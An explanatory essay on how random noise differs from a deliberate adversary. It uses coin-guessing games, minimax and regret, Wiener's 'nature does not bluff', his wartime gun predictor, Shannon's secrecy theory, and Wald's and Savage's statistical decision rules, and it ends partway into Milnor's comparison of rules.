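# Random noise and deliberate deception as obstacles to knowledge and control

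## What separates random noise from deliberate deception?

Random noise and deliberate deception both cause errors for anyone trying to learn about the world or control part of it. Noise is error from a process that does not respond to the observer's methods, such as static on a telephone line or the scatter of repeated measurements. Deception comes from an opponent who wants the observer to believe something false and who may change tactics once the observer catches on. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), described the two around 1950 as devils, only one of which plays tricks. Statisticians, engineers, economists and intelligence analysts have had to make a similar distinction, because a method that is ideal against noise can fail against an opponent.

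A guessing game with a coin is enough to show why, and it supplies most of the vocabulary.

### A biased coin

In each round, a guesser calls heads or tails, someone tosses a coin, and the guesser wins if the call was right. The coin lands heads 70% of the time. The tosses are *i.i.d. data* ("independent and identically distributed") because no toss affects any other and the bias never changes. The tails that make a call of heads wrong are *noise* in the sense above, because their rate doesn't depend on what the guesser calls.

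Suppose the guesser calls heads with probability q. The chance of winning a round is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which simplifies to 0.3 + 0.4q. This is highest at q = 1, so the best rule is to call heads every time, which wins about 70 rounds in 100. Many people would rather match the coin by calling heads seven times in ten, but that wins only about 58. Earlier throws don't affect the next one, so no amount of study can recover the 30 or so rounds that the best rule loses.

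*Entropy* measures, in bits, how uncertain a probability distribution leaves one. For two outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

A fair coin gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit. The 70% coin gives 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737, or about 0.88 bits, and a coin with two heads gives 0. By this measure the 70% coin is nearly as uncertain as a fair one, even though someone who knows the bias can expect 20 more wins in 100 flips.

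### An opponent takes over the coin

Suppose a person now sets the coin by hand under a cup and wins whenever the guesser loses. Game theorists call this contest matching pennies. If she has learned that the guesser always calls heads, she sets tails every time and the guesser wins nothing. Always calling heads was the best rule against the tossed coin, but it is the worst rule against her, even though a run of 100 tails has zero entropy.

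An *adversary* is a source of error that chooses its actions to make the observer or controller do badly. Suppose an opponent sets a coin to heads or tails in each of 100 rounds, and a guesser tries to call it. An *oblivious adversary* fixes all its moves before the game begins, but it may know the guesser's rule. If the rule is "always heads", it can choose 100 tails in advance and win every round. An *adaptive adversary* chooses each move after seeing the observer's earlier moves. This helps it against a guesser who flips a separate fair coin once, before the first round, and repeats that call for the rest of the game. Any sequence fixed in advance gives this guesser 50 wins on average, since each setting of the opponent's coin has an even chance of matching the call. An adaptive opponent sees the first call and sets the opposite side from then on, so the guesser wins at most one round.

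A still stronger opponent sees the current call before setting the coin, and no guessing rule, random or otherwise, wins a single round against her. Pokutta and Xu (2017), in *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited*, call an adversary anticipatory if its move can depend on the random draw that the learner makes in the same round. An ordinary adaptive adversary can use only the draws of earlier rounds. Specialists have missed this distinction. Pokutta and Xu construct a counterexample to a published theorem in robust optimisation, the field that looks for decisions that do well under the worst possible data. The method behind the theorem relied on random draws for protection but let the adversary respond to those same draws.

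None of these opponents has yet deceived anyone. *Deception* is an action by an adversary meant to make its target believe something false, and an opponent can set tails against someone who always calls heads without creating any false belief. Suppose the opponent sets heads in 70 of the first 100 rounds, in no visible order, with a penny at stake each time. The guesser concludes that the source is a biased coin, calls heads throughout and comes out 40 pennies ahead. The opponent then proposes one more round for 100 pennies and sets tails, leaving the guesser 60 pennies down. The guesser's inference would have been sound for a coin, because a fair one shows 70 or more heads in 100 throws only about once in 25,000 tries. The mistake was to assume that the next round would be produced in the same way as the first 100.

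### The safe rule and its price

A guesser who fears an opponent can use a *mixed strategy*, which picks actions at random with chosen probabilities, so that the opponent cannot predict the action. Suppose the guesser again calls heads with probability q, with a fresh random draw each round. An opponent who knows q but not the draw will set whichever side the guesser calls less often. The guesser then wins with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is smaller, and this worst-case probability is highest when q = 1/2. Guessing by a fair coin therefore wins about 50 rounds in 100 against anyone who cannot see the draw in advance. This is the game's *minimax rule*, the one with the smallest worst-case loss.

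In 1928 the Hungarian-born mathematician John von Neumann proved that the result for the coin game extends to any contest between two players in which one side's gain is the other's loss and each has a finite list of options. If both may use mixed strategies, there is an average payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can stop him from exceeding. Equivalently, this *minimax theorem* says that a player does no worse by having to announce a mixed strategy in advance. Without randomising, a guesser who must announce a call before the opponent sets the coin loses every round, and one who hears the opponent's setting first wins every round. With the best mixed strategies, the guesser wins 50 percent of rounds on average, whichever player announces first.

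Safety has a price, which falls due when no opponent exists.

| Guesser's rule | Wins in 100 against the 70% coin | Wins in 100 against an opponent who knows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 70 | 0 |
| Heads with probability 0.7 | 58 | 30 |
| Heads with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 |

Moving from the top row to the bottom gives up 20 rounds against the coin to secure 50 against the opponent, which is a good trade only if the opponent is likely enough. If the guesser puts the chance of facing the opponent at r, always calling heads wins 70(1 − r) rounds on average, and calling by a fair coin flip wins 50 regardless. The two are equal at r = 2/7, or about 29%. Below that figure, the guesser should always call heads. This calculation treats r as fixed, but r may depend on the rule, since an opponent would seek out a guesser known for always calling heads.

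The loss can exceed 20 rounds. If the coin alternated between heads and tails, a guesser who noticed would win every round, and one who kept to the fair coin would forgo 50. Counting heads and tails would not reveal the pattern, because the two are equally frequent and an entropy calculated from their frequencies alone is the full 1 bit. Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015) point out in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* that randomising one's own moves is easy, while recognising that the other side's moves are not random can be arbitrarily hard. A guesser who follows the minimax rule does not need to recognise such patterns, but gives up any extra rounds that recognising them would have won.

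A different yardstick, *regret*, compares the guesser with what was possible on the sequence that actually occurred. It is the loss a decision-maker suffers beyond that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues (2018), in *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality*, write it as

regret = Σ ℓ(zₜ, fₜ) − min over f of Σ ℓ(zₜ, f),

where fₜ is the player's choice in round t, zₜ is the adversary's, and ℓ is the resulting loss. Count a wrong call as a loss of 1. If the coin shows 70 heads in 100, the fair-coin guesser loses about 50 rounds and the best fixed call loses 30, for a regret of 20. Against the opponent's 100 tails, "always heads" has a regret of 100. The fair coin has a regret of 50 on that same sequence, so the safest rule by one yardstick is mediocre by the other. That leaves room for rules that keep randomising but lean towards the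 side that has been winning, and learning theorists have found some whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero even against an adaptive adversary.

### The criterion of response

Which column of the table applies depends on whether the source of error changes in response to the observer's method. If the observer had used a different method, the 70% coin's errors would have been the same, but the opponent's would have been different. This is true even if she is oblivious and wrote her list the night before, because she wrote it with the guesser's rule in mind.

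The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives an example with both kinds of hazard. A fugitive must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, falling rocks give a 10% chance of death on another, and cobras give a 20% chance on the third. He can learn these risks by watching, since nothing is concealing them, and if nothing else threatens him he should take the safe bridge. But if a pursuer with a gun is on the far bank, she will kill him if she waits at the bridge he chooses. If he reasons that he should take the safe bridge, she can follow the same reasoning and wait there. His best plan is to choose at random, taking the safe bridge with probability 36/121, the rocks with 40/121 and the cobras with 45/121. He uses the safe bridge least because she watches it most. He then survives about 60% of the time wherever she waits, whereas choosing each bridge with equal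 probability would give him about a 57% chance if she always guarded the safe one. The risks from rocks and cobras are fixed inputs to this calculation, while the pursuer's probabilities of waiting at each bridge are part of its result.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* uses the same distinction to separate decision theory from game theory. Decision theory treats outcomes as moves of nature with given likelihoods, whereas a game theorist has to derive the likelihoods from the other players' reasoning. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, calls confusing the two the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who believed he was alone until he found a footprint. In his examples, the probability of a police patrol changes if drivers stop speeding, whereas the probability of rain stays the same if people stay indoors. Standard expected-utility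 calculations are not justified in the police case, because they assume that the state of the world is independent of what the decision-maker does.

Suppose a driver gains 1 unit by speeding unobserved and loses 4 by speeding in front of a patrol, both relative to obeying the limit. Drivers are then indifferent between speeding and obeying when patrols are out one-fifth of the time. If a higher fine raises the loss to 9, they are indifferent at one-tenth. The equilibrium rate of speeding is the one that leaves the police indifferent between patrolling and resting, and it doesn't depend on the driver's fine. The heavier fine therefore halves the patrols and leaves the rate of speeding unchanged. Tsebelis grants that speeding would fall at first, before the police adjust. His result also depends on the police being able to adjust. If the law fixes their hours, patrols are much like the weather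 to a driver, because they don't respond to what drivers do, and heavier fines should deter speeding.

Several other distinctions are easy to mistake for this one.

Conscious intent is neither necessary nor sufficient to distinguish deception from noise. In an extract from *The Survival Game* on the website of the bookseller Powell's, a cheetah and a gazelle each act as if they had anticipated the other, though this behavior comes from evolution rather than awareness. Tsebelis likewise argues that drivers and police would reach the same equilibrium if each merely switched to whatever had been working better, without understanding the whole game. Conversely, suppose a saboteur wants to ruin a survey but has no idea how the analyst will process it, and he alters answers by rolling dice. The analyst can treat his changes as noise even though he made them maliciously.

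Not knowing the probabilities is a separate difficulty. A guesser who does not know a coin's bias can estimate it by counting the results, and nothing about the coin interferes with this. If the coin lands on one side 70% of the time, the other side will come up more often in the first 11 throws about 8 times in 100, and this risk keeps falling with more throws.

A changing world does not imply an opponent either. Suppose the coin wears unevenly, so that its chance of heads falls from 70% to 30% over several thousand throws. The data are no longer i.i.d., and "always heads" eventually loses most rounds, much as it would against a person. But a guesser who goes by the majority of the last 50 throws will follow the change and win nearly 70% of rounds again once it ends. An opponent who discovered the 50-round window would work out the same majority and choose the other side every time.

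Noise and deception can even follow the same probability distribution. The opponent's minimax plan is to set the coin by a fair toss, and no statistical test could tell the resulting record from random noise. More generally, Abernethy and colleagues prove that, for a large class of prediction games, the smallest regret a player can guarantee against a hostile adversary equals the regret that the worst possible random process would cause a player who knew that process. An adversary may therefore look like chance for as long as the guesser keeps guessing by a fair toss. The difference appears when the guesser starts to favour heads, because a real coin would go on as before, while the opponent, once she noticed, would begin to set tails.

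## Why did Wiener say that nature does not bluff?

Wiener said that nature does not bluff partly because a scientist who expects nature to react to his methods, as the opponent with the coin reacts to the guesser, will waste effort defending against moves that never come. Wiener (1950) argued this for general readers in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, starting from an old quarrel about evil. The argument is in the second and eleventh chapters of the revised 1954 edition.

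### The two devils

The Manichaeans, followers of the third-century prophet Mani, believed that good and evil are separate powers at war with each other. Augustine of Hippo belonged to the sect as a young man but came to think that evil is only a lack of good. Wiener used the two views to ask what sort of opponent a scientist has. The scientist looks for order, and the opponent is disorder, or entropy in the physicists' sense, which tends to increase in any system cut off from its surroundings.

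In Wiener's account, the Manichaean devil wants to win and will use any trick to do so. It keeps its policy secret and changes it if anyone begins to work it out. The Augustinian devil is only "the measure of our own weakness". Uncovering its policy may take all our resources, but once uncovered, the policy will not change just to confuse us again. Wiener called this devil stupid and thought that intelligence could defeat it thoroughly.

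That is too hopeful in one respect, because the Augustinian devil stands for chance as well as ignorance. In his preface, Wiener likens the random element in physics to Augustine's idea of evil as incompleteness. A guesser who knows the exact bias of the 70% coin still loses about 30 rounds in 100.

Neither ignorance nor chance involves bluffing, an idea Wiener took from von Neumann's theory of games. He stressed that a poker player bluffs not only to win with bad cards, but also to keep the other players from being certain that a bet means good ones. To see what this uncertainty is worth, suppose there are 100 chips in the pot, and Ann is equally likely to draw a winning or a losing hand. She may bet another 100, and Bob, who can't see her hand, must match the bet or give up the pot. If Ann bets only on winning hands, Bob gives up whenever she bets, and she averages 50 chips a hand.

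If she also bets on half of her losing hands, she averages 75 chips a hand, whatever Bob does. If he always gives up, she takes the pot on three quarters of the hands. If he always matches her, she loses 100 chips on a quarter of the hands but gains 200 on half of them. Bluffing is profitable even if Bob catches every bluff, because it leads him to match her bets when she has a good hand.

Wiener relied on Albert Einstein's remark that "The Lord is subtle, but he isn't simply mean," which he took to mean that the forces of nature do not bluff. A physical law may be very hard to find, but finding it doesn't cause it to change. Wiener wrote that if a physicist climbs one range of mountains and sees another beyond it, nobody has put it there to frustrate him. He limited this claim to inanimate nature.

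### Best moments and worst moments

Wiener thought that this made research different from a contest. A physicist can take as long as he likes over his experiments, because nature will not change in response to his methods. His results therefore depend on his best moments, whereas a chess player's depend on his worst, because an alert opponent will take advantage of a single mistake. Wiener admitted that he might be prejudiced, since he had done effective work in science but often played chess badly through carelessness.

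Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. A physicist whose experiments each have a 5% chance of success has about a 95% chance of at least one success in 60 attempts. A chess player who has a 5% chance of making a losing blunder on each move has only about a 13% chance of getting through 40 moves without one.

The physicist must also be able to tell a real success from an accidental one. If each of the 60 experiments has a 5% chance of seeming to work by accident, he has the same 95% chance of at least one false success, even though no opponent is deceiving him. He can check by repeating whatever seemed to work. An accident will recur only one time in 20, while a real effect will keep turning up. This test is sound because nature keeps to the same rules. In the coin game, 100 rounds of apparent regularity were a poor guide to the next round because the opponent had arranged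 them to mislead.

### The cost of suspicion

Wiener considered the objection that, even if nature isn't malicious, a scientist might play safe by using only methods that would work if it were. An example he had of such caution was the work of the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot and the linguist Roman Jakobson. They treated communication as a game in which speaker and listener are partners against everything that garbles the message, including people who try to jam it. In von Neumann's theory, each side must assume that the other is using its best policy, so both sides bluff. That assumption is sensible against a real jammer, and coding theorists have since worked out how much more damage a jammer can do than random noise.

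Wiener replied that treating nature with a detective's suspicion is "shadow-boxing with ghosts". A scientist who did so would spend most of his time frustrating tricks that nobody was going to play, and trailing suspects who would have answered a direct question. To be effective, he must be naive, even deliberately so. Wiener also blamed the "detective-mindedness" of scientific administrators for the barrenness of much research in his day, though he gave no evidence for this.

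Such caution, like the guesser's fair coin, is worthwhile only if an opponent is likely enough. Wiener was in effect claiming that, for a physicist, the chance of facing one is close to zero. Some statisticians of the time, however, were designing rules on the assumption that nature is hostile.

Wiener's evidence was that working physicists had not found nature actively resisting them. But he wrote that no amount of demonstration can prove that nature obeys laws, whether strict or statistical. For all we know, the world might at any moment become like the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the hoops walk away and the Queen changes the rules as she pleases. He accepted that Einstein's remark was a statement of faith, and held that science is impossible without such faith.

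The argument from wasted effort does not require faith that the world has regularities. If it had none, a naive scientist would lose nothing by looking for them, because no other method would work either. But he could lose a great deal to a malicious opponent, because a more cautious method might have protected him. Wiener therefore needs malice to be unlikely, and the record of physics is some evidence that it is.

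Wiener wrote that the scientist's habit of treating his opponent as an honourable enemy tends to make him "the dupe of unprincipled people in war and in politics", and conjurors have fooled scientists who had the same habit. He thought the opposite habit, expecting an opponent to deceive, was just as damaging in science. A soldier learns to see life as a conflict between people, and a member of a militant order, whether he follows Ignatius Loyola or Lenin, cares more about having his beliefs on the right side than about keeping an open mind.

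Wiener also thought the Augustinian view is hard to maintain. John Milton faced this difficulty in *Paradise Lost*. If God is all-powerful, Satan's revolt cannot succeed, so for the poem to work, Satan has to act as though he might win. Wiener argued that in politics, sliding into Manichaeanism leads to witch-hunts, because they flourish only where people believe witchcraft is possible. His examples were Lavrenti Beria, who ran Stalin's secret police, and Joseph McCarthy, the American senator who hunted communists.

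The mechanism is plausible, because an investigator who expects a cunning enemy can count a denial, or even a lack of evidence, as a sign of cunning, and then nothing can clear the accused. But the suspicion may still have grounds. Governments do have to deal with spies, and Wiener had said that naive people are easy prey in politics.

### Hysteria and germs

Wiener mentioned two exceptions, both from living nature. One was hysteria, a former psychiatric diagnosis for symptoms such as paralysis without a physical cause. He believed that patients often produce these symptoms to fool an audience, frequently without being aware of the intention. The other was disease. Just when medicine seems to have conquered a germ, the germ may mutate and show traits that look designed to put doctors back where they started.

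Whether or not that view of hysteria is right, neither problem depends on conscious malice, and the germs show this more clearly. Suppose a drug kills all but one in 10,000 of a million bacteria, and the 100 survivors happen to be resistant. After about 13 doublings, they restore the original number, and the drug is then useless. A different drug would have left different survivors, so the doctor's later failures depend on the method he chose. Because the bacteria respond to that choice, they count as an opponent even though they have no malice.

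Bacteria are still a much weaker opponent than Wiener's Manichaean devil, because they cannot bluff. Natural selection works only on what the drug has already done, and no strain hides its resistance to lure the doctor into relying on the drug. If one bacterium in 10,000 resists each of two drugs, and the two kinds of resistance arise independently, only one in 100 million will resist both. A population of a million then has about a 1% chance of containing such a bacterium. A doctor can therefore work out in advance that giving both drugs at once will usually end the infection.

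### The anti-aircraft predictor

During the Second World War, Wiener tried to predict a human opponent with the kind of method he later recommended for nature. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Galison, 1994) quotes a letter of 20 September 1940 in which Wiener asked Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, to find him something useful to do. Bush's National Defense Research Committee had a section for fire control, the aiming of guns at moving targets. *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (Mindell, 1996) describes how this section took over much of the pre-war work on automatic control.

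Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on a device to predict where a bomber would be when a shell reached it. The shell could take up to 20 seconds to arrive, as the historian of science Peter Galison explained in an interview, *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003).

Existing predictors were designed on the assumption that a plane flew in a straight line, and they smoothed out any deviations. But planes do not always fly straight, and the crews who track them make errors. In *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, Wiener (1942) reported that his first design predicted well along straight stretches but overshot enormously when the plane turned. He then looked for the best compromise between accuracy and stability, and defined the best prediction as the one with the smallest average squared distance from the plane's true position.

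Wiener knew this measure, the squared distance, had faults. A shell that bursts 100 yards from a plane is about as useless as one that bursts a mile away, but when the distances are squared, the second miss counts as about 300 times worse. He chose the measure because he could handle it mathematically.

The device was to work from the last ten seconds of flight. Along each coordinate, let d₀ be the distance covered in the latest second, d₁ the distance covered in the second before, and so on back to d₉. Wiener's formula then amounts to

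position 20 seconds ahead = present position + x₀d₀ + x₁d₁ + … + x₉d₉.

For a plane flying straight at a constant speed, any weights x₀ to x₉ that add up to 20 would give the right answer. For real flight, Wiener calculated the weights from *autocorrelations*. The autocorrelation for a gap of three seconds, for example, is the average, over the whole record, of each one-second movement multiplied by the movement three seconds later. These averages measure how much the plane's motion in one second carries over into later ones. Solving a set of linear equations then gives the weights with the smallest average squared error.

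The method works only if the averages stay much the same from one stretch of flight to another. Wiener wrote that whether they do is a question of fact in each case. A pilot meets this condition if he keeps his habits, but not if he changes them because the guns have become accurate.

The first trials were encouraging. Bigelow built an apparatus in which an operator chased a moving spot of light along a wall, using a control designed to mislead his sense of touch and movement. The task was beyond his ability, which kept his errors statistically steady, and a circuit tuned on earlier runs could predict them to a significant degree. Wiener then tried the method on a flight recorded at Camp Davis, an American anti-aircraft base. Using ten seconds of past data to predict 20 seconds ahead, it did not substantially improve on existing practice. In his interview with Najafi, Galison puts the useful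 range at a couple of seconds and says that even ten was too far.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the enemy outwitted the machine. The Camp Davis data came from American test flights, and Technology and Society's *Reintroducing Wiener* reports that the device never saw combat. Poor tracking may have contributed to the machine's poor results. Wiener noted that tracking errors are strongest at periods of about ten seconds, which was also the length of the record he was predicting from. The statistics of a series can also change without an opponent. *An Extension of Wiener's Theory of Prediction* (1950) treats such changes as common in practice and finds that, when they occur, the available theories rarely lead to the best possible predictor.

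The fire-control committee expected the enemy to adapt if fire control succeeded. In a note circulated with Wiener's report, it observed that if defenses became deadly enough against aircraft flying straight, the enemy would have to fly other courses, and the straight-line problem would become relatively unimportant.

An enemy could also have adapted to a statistical predictor, but over a longer period. A pilot can't see the prediction and may not change his habits in the 20 seconds before a shell arrives, so it can be reasonable to treat him as a statistical series for that long. But an air force that has been losing bombers for a month is likely to change the way it flies.

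### Galison's reading

In his article, Galison presents Wiener's image of people and nature as an extension of the struggle between the bomber and the predictor. In the interview, he contrasts Wiener's enemy, a cold-blooded calculator merged with his machine, with the subhuman foe of wartime racial propaganda and the anonymous people beneath a bomber. Gunners could neither see nor question the pilot, so Wiener treated pilot and plane as a single "black box", which an engineer describes only by its inputs and outputs. If the plane rocked from side to side, it made no difference whether the cause was the pilot, a design fault or the wind. Wiener later described his own side's gunners in this way, and then human beings in general.

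The two devils fit this reading only in part. Wiener describes research as a game against an arch-enemy, as one would expect if Galison is right, but he concludes that the physicist does not face anything like an enemy pilot. Galison describes the Augustinian devil as an enemy who calculates but cannot change the rules, whereas Wiener says it is not a power at all. The predictor fits the opposite description better, since it treated a man who could change his policy as if he were a force of nature.

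Galison also recounts a dispute relevant to whether an opponent needs a mind. In 1943 Wiener and his colleagues defined behaviour as purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that this definition ruled out nothing, since even a roulette wheel weighted with lead would qualify. Wiener and a colleague accepted that the wheel was purposeful but called it passive, unlike a guided torpedo.

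We can tell random noise from a deliberate opponent by whether it responds to what we do. A gambler who moves his bet doesn't change where a weighted wheel tends to stop, so he can learn its bias. A ship that turns to escape a guided torpedo makes the torpedo turn too, even though nobody is aboard the torpedo.

### A cipher and a noisy line

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, saw noise and an enemy's secrecy as more alike than Wiener's distinction between two devils would suggest. History of Information's *Claude Shannon Writes the Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* traces his work on ciphers to a classified memorandum of 1 September 1945, which led to a published paper in 1949. Shannon wrote that, to a codebreaker, a secrecy system is almost identical with a noisy communication system. Random errors alter a message on a noisy line, while a randomly chosen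 key determines how the sender alters it in a cipher. Both the listener and the codebreaker have to work out the original message from what they receive.

Shannon could therefore measure both problems by the entropy that remains after the receiver has seen the altered message, which he called the *equivocation*. His example was a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter the same number of places along the alphabet and so has only 26 keys. He took a text beginning "creases to" and used tables of English letter frequencies to calculate what a codebreaker should believe after intercepting each letter.

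| Letters intercepted | Equivocation (converted to bits) | Probability of the true text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 3% |
| 2 | 3.2 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 37% |
| 5 | 0 | 100% |

After four letters, a wrong solution was still ahead at 63%, and the fifth letter ruled it out.

Shannon saw two main differences between a cipher and noise. A cipher usually transforms the message in a more complicated way. Also, the sender usually picks a key from a finite list, whereas noise on a line is often new at every moment, as if it came from an infinite one. The codebreaker in the example succeeds because every letter he intercepts is further evidence about the same key.

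Shannon's list does not include hostility, although the sender wants the codebreaker to fail. Once the sender has transmitted a message, its key can't change in response to the codebreaker's methods, so the codebreaker can work on it much as Wiener's physicist works on nature. The sender can respond in the next message by using a new key, which can make the old solution useless.

A sender can also prevent a codebreaker from learning anything about a message from the intercepted text. Shannon defined *perfect secrecy* as the case in which that text leaves the probability of every possible message unchanged. Suppose the message is either "yes" or "no", and the sender tosses a fair coin to choose between two keys. One key uses 0 for yes and 1 for no, and the other does the reverse. Either message then has a 50% chance of being sent as 0. If the codebreaker gave "yes" a probability of 80% before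 intercepting a 0, Bayes' theorem gives him 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 afterwards, which is still 80%.

To protect messages of any length in this way, whatever their probabilities, the sender needs at least as many equally likely keys as there are possible messages. According to History of Information, every theoretically unbreakable cipher must meet the requirements of the *one-time pad*, a random key as long as the message that the sender uses only once. Each letter of the key is then independent of the others, like noise on a line. A sender who wants perfect concealment has to imitate noise, just as the opponent in the coin game did best by tossing a fair coin. The codebreaker still knows exactly as much about the message as he did before, but he has not been deceived, because he believes nothing false.

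## Should a statistician treat nature as an opponent?

A statistician can reasonably plan as if nature were an opponent when this protection sacrifices little accuracy, but it often loses more accuracy than it saves. Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, built such planning into statistical theory in the same year that Wiener told scientists it was wasted effort.

### Wald's game

Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, described every statistical problem as a game between nature and an experimenter. In one example, an inspector must accept or reject a batch of goods after testing only some of them. Nature chooses the proportion of defective items. The inspector chooses a *decision function*, a complete rule for how many items to test and what to do after each possible result. His *risk* is the average loss from wrong decisions plus the cost of testing, given the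 proportion nature chose.

If the inspector knew the *prior*, meaning how likely each proportion was, he could pick the *Bayes rule*, which has the lowest average risk. Wald thought that in many problems no prior exists, and that where one does, the experimenter usually doesn't know it. For those cases he offered the minimax rule, the decision function whose largest risk is smallest.

Wald wrote that since the experimenter doesn't know nature's choice, it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if nature wished to maximise the risk, though we can hardly say that it does.

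Wald also had a mathematical reason for using the game, which doesn't depend on treating nature as an opponent. A decision rule is wasteful if another rule is never worse and sometimes better. He extended von Neumann's theory to prove that, under very general conditions, every rule that isn't wasteful in this sense is a Bayes rule for some prior, or a limit of such rules. A statistician who finds a hostile nature absurd can still use this theorem to narrow the choice of rules. Robbins (1951), in a review of Wald's book also titled *Statistical decision functions*, thought the theorem would be the book's main interest for anyone indifferent to minimax rules.

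### Estimating a proportion

Suppose a statistician tosses a coin 100 times, sees x heads and has to estimate p, the chance of heads. His loss is the square of his error. The obvious estimate is the sample proportion, x/100. Its risk, or expected loss, is p(1 − p)/100, which is highest for a fair coin, at 0.0025. The minimax estimate, which makes the highest risk as small as possible, is (x + 5)/110. It is a little closer to one half than the sample proportion is, except when x is 50 and the two are equal.

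| True chance of heads | Risk of x/100 | Risk of (x + 5)/110 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00250 | 0.00207 |
| 0.7 | 0.00210 | 0.00207 |
| 0.9 | 0.00090 | 0.00207 |
| 0.99 | 0.00010 | 0.00207 |

The minimax estimate has the same risk for every value of p because its two sources of error offset each other. Its variance is 100p(1 − p)/110². Its average differs from p by (5 − 10p)/110, which squared is [25 − 100p(1 − p)]/110². The terms in p cancel in the sum, which is 25/110², or about 0.00207. This is lower than the risk of the sample proportion only when p is between about 0.29 and 0.71.

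To see why no other rule has a lower maximum risk, suppose that nature draws p from a Beta(5, 5) distribution, a hill-shaped curve centred on one half with height proportional to p⁴(1 − p)⁴. A statistician who starts from this prior and sees x heads should estimate p as (x + 5)/110, as if he had seen five heads and five tails before the first toss. This estimate is the Bayes rule for the prior, so no other rule has a lower average risk under it. Its risk is 0.00207 for every p, so its average risk is also 0.00207. A rule's largest risk is at least as big as its average, so every rule has a risk of at least 0.00207 for some p. *Minimax estimation* (Hoff, 2013) derives the result for any number of tosses.

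Beta(5, 5) is therefore a *least favourable prior*, one that maximises the average risk of a statistician who knows the prior and makes the best use of it. Coins near one half are the hardest to estimate, and this prior puts about 82% of its weight on the range where the minimax estimate is the better one. A hostile nature would still have to mix its choices, like the opponent in the coin game, because a statistician who knew that every coin was fair would always answer one half and never be wrong.

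In this problem, a statistician who assumes that nature is hostile makes the same estimate as one who isn't thinking about opponents but already believes that the coin is probably close to fair. Other priors would also lead to this estimate. Hoff notes that only the first n + 1 moments of the prior (the averages of p, p², p³ and so on) affect it, where n is the number of tosses.

The least favourable prior is an odd belief to hold about a coin, because it changes with the experiment. For n tosses it is Beta(√n/2, √n/2), which has a standard deviation of about 0.15 for 100 tosses and about 0.05 for 10,000. Planning to toss a coin more often is no reason to become more confident that it is nearly fair. The prior also depends on the penalty. If the statistician divides the squared error by p(1 − p), so that errors about lopsided coins count for more, Hoff shows that the sample proportion becomes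 minimax, and a least favourable prior then treats all values of p as equally likely. These priors describe an opponent who responds to the statistician's methods, which a real coin does not do.

### The price in tosses

If the coin is fair, a statistician using the sample proportion would need 121 tosses to be as accurate as the minimax estimate is with 100, so the minimax estimate's caution saves 21 tosses. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, he would need only 44, so the same caution wastes the other 56.

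The minimax estimate compares less favorably with the sample proportion as data accumulate. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) works through the case of 100,000 tosses. The minimax estimate is then better only if p is within about 0.04 of one half, and its risk there is lower by at most 0.64%. At p = 0.6 its risk is 3.5% higher. Anyone who sees more than a 16% chance that p lies outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6 should therefore prefer the sample proportion. Robbins found it "very hard to believe in the superiority" of the minimax estimate, and did not think the example unusual. He considered the minimax rule extremely pessimistic and a fully known prior extremely optimistic, and expected most statisticians to fall between the two, with only vague feelings about how often each possibility occurs.

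### Savage's version

Leonard Savage, an American statistician who thought that probabilities express personal opinion, raised another objection to Wald's rule. Wald had stated the rule in terms of how badly things turn out, and Savage thought this form untenable because it can lead a person to ignore evidence.

In his example, someone about to climb a ladder wonders whether it is defective. A new ladder costs 1 unit. Using the old one brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and an injury worth 10 if it is defective. If he wants to minimize his worst possible loss, he buys a new ladder and never loses more than 1. Suppose he also has a free test that is right 95% of the time. If the ladder is defective and he follows the test, his average loss is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10, or 1.45. This is more than the 1 he would lose by buying a new ladder, so he throws the old one away whatever the test shows.

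Savage proposed minimising the largest regret instead, where regret is the shortfall from the best the person could have done had he known the truth. Savage called this "loss" because he found "regret" too emotional a word. Throwing away a sound ladder has a regret of 2, and climbing a defective one has a regret of 9. Without the test, the person's best choice is to discard the ladder with probability 9/11, which limits his expected regret to about 1.6. If he obeys the test, his expected regret is at most 0.45, so by this criterion the test is worth using.

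The change also matters for coins. Savage discusses a problem from the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann in which a person watches some tosses and then names a number g between 0 and 1. He pays a fine of (1 − g)² if the next toss is heads and g² if it is tails. If the coin lands heads with probability p, his average fine is (g − p)² + p(1 − p). Naming one half makes this 0.25 for every coin, and no rule can beat 0.25 if the coin is fair. Under Wald's version he should therefore name one half even after 100 heads in a row. Regret excludes p(1 − p), the part of the fine that nobody could avoid. This leaves the estimation problem above, and its minimax answer after 100 heads is 105/110, or about 0.95.

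According to Savage, people had called the minimax rule ultra-pessimistic, and even thought it assumes that nature is malevolent, because they confused regret with bad outcomes. But using regret instead of risk doesn't help with the original problem of estimating a proportion. The two are the same there, because a statistician who knew the proportion p would make no error. Savage accepted the example as a valid objection to his own version of the rule.

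Savage gave another example in the 1950s. Suppose someone offers an even-money bet that petrol engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. Refusing a winning bet and accepting a losing one have the same regret, so a person following the rule would decide by flipping a coin. But Savage expected his readers to consider a bet against obsolescence a very sound investment.

### Milnor's comparison

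If each of these rules has absurd consequences, listing the properties a sensible rule should have might lead to a better one. The mathematician John Milnor tried this in *Games Against Nature* (1951), written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He compared four rules for someone who knows the payoff of each act in each state of the world but has no idea which state is true. He showed that the rules can disagree completely, using an example in which a person must choose one of four acts outright.

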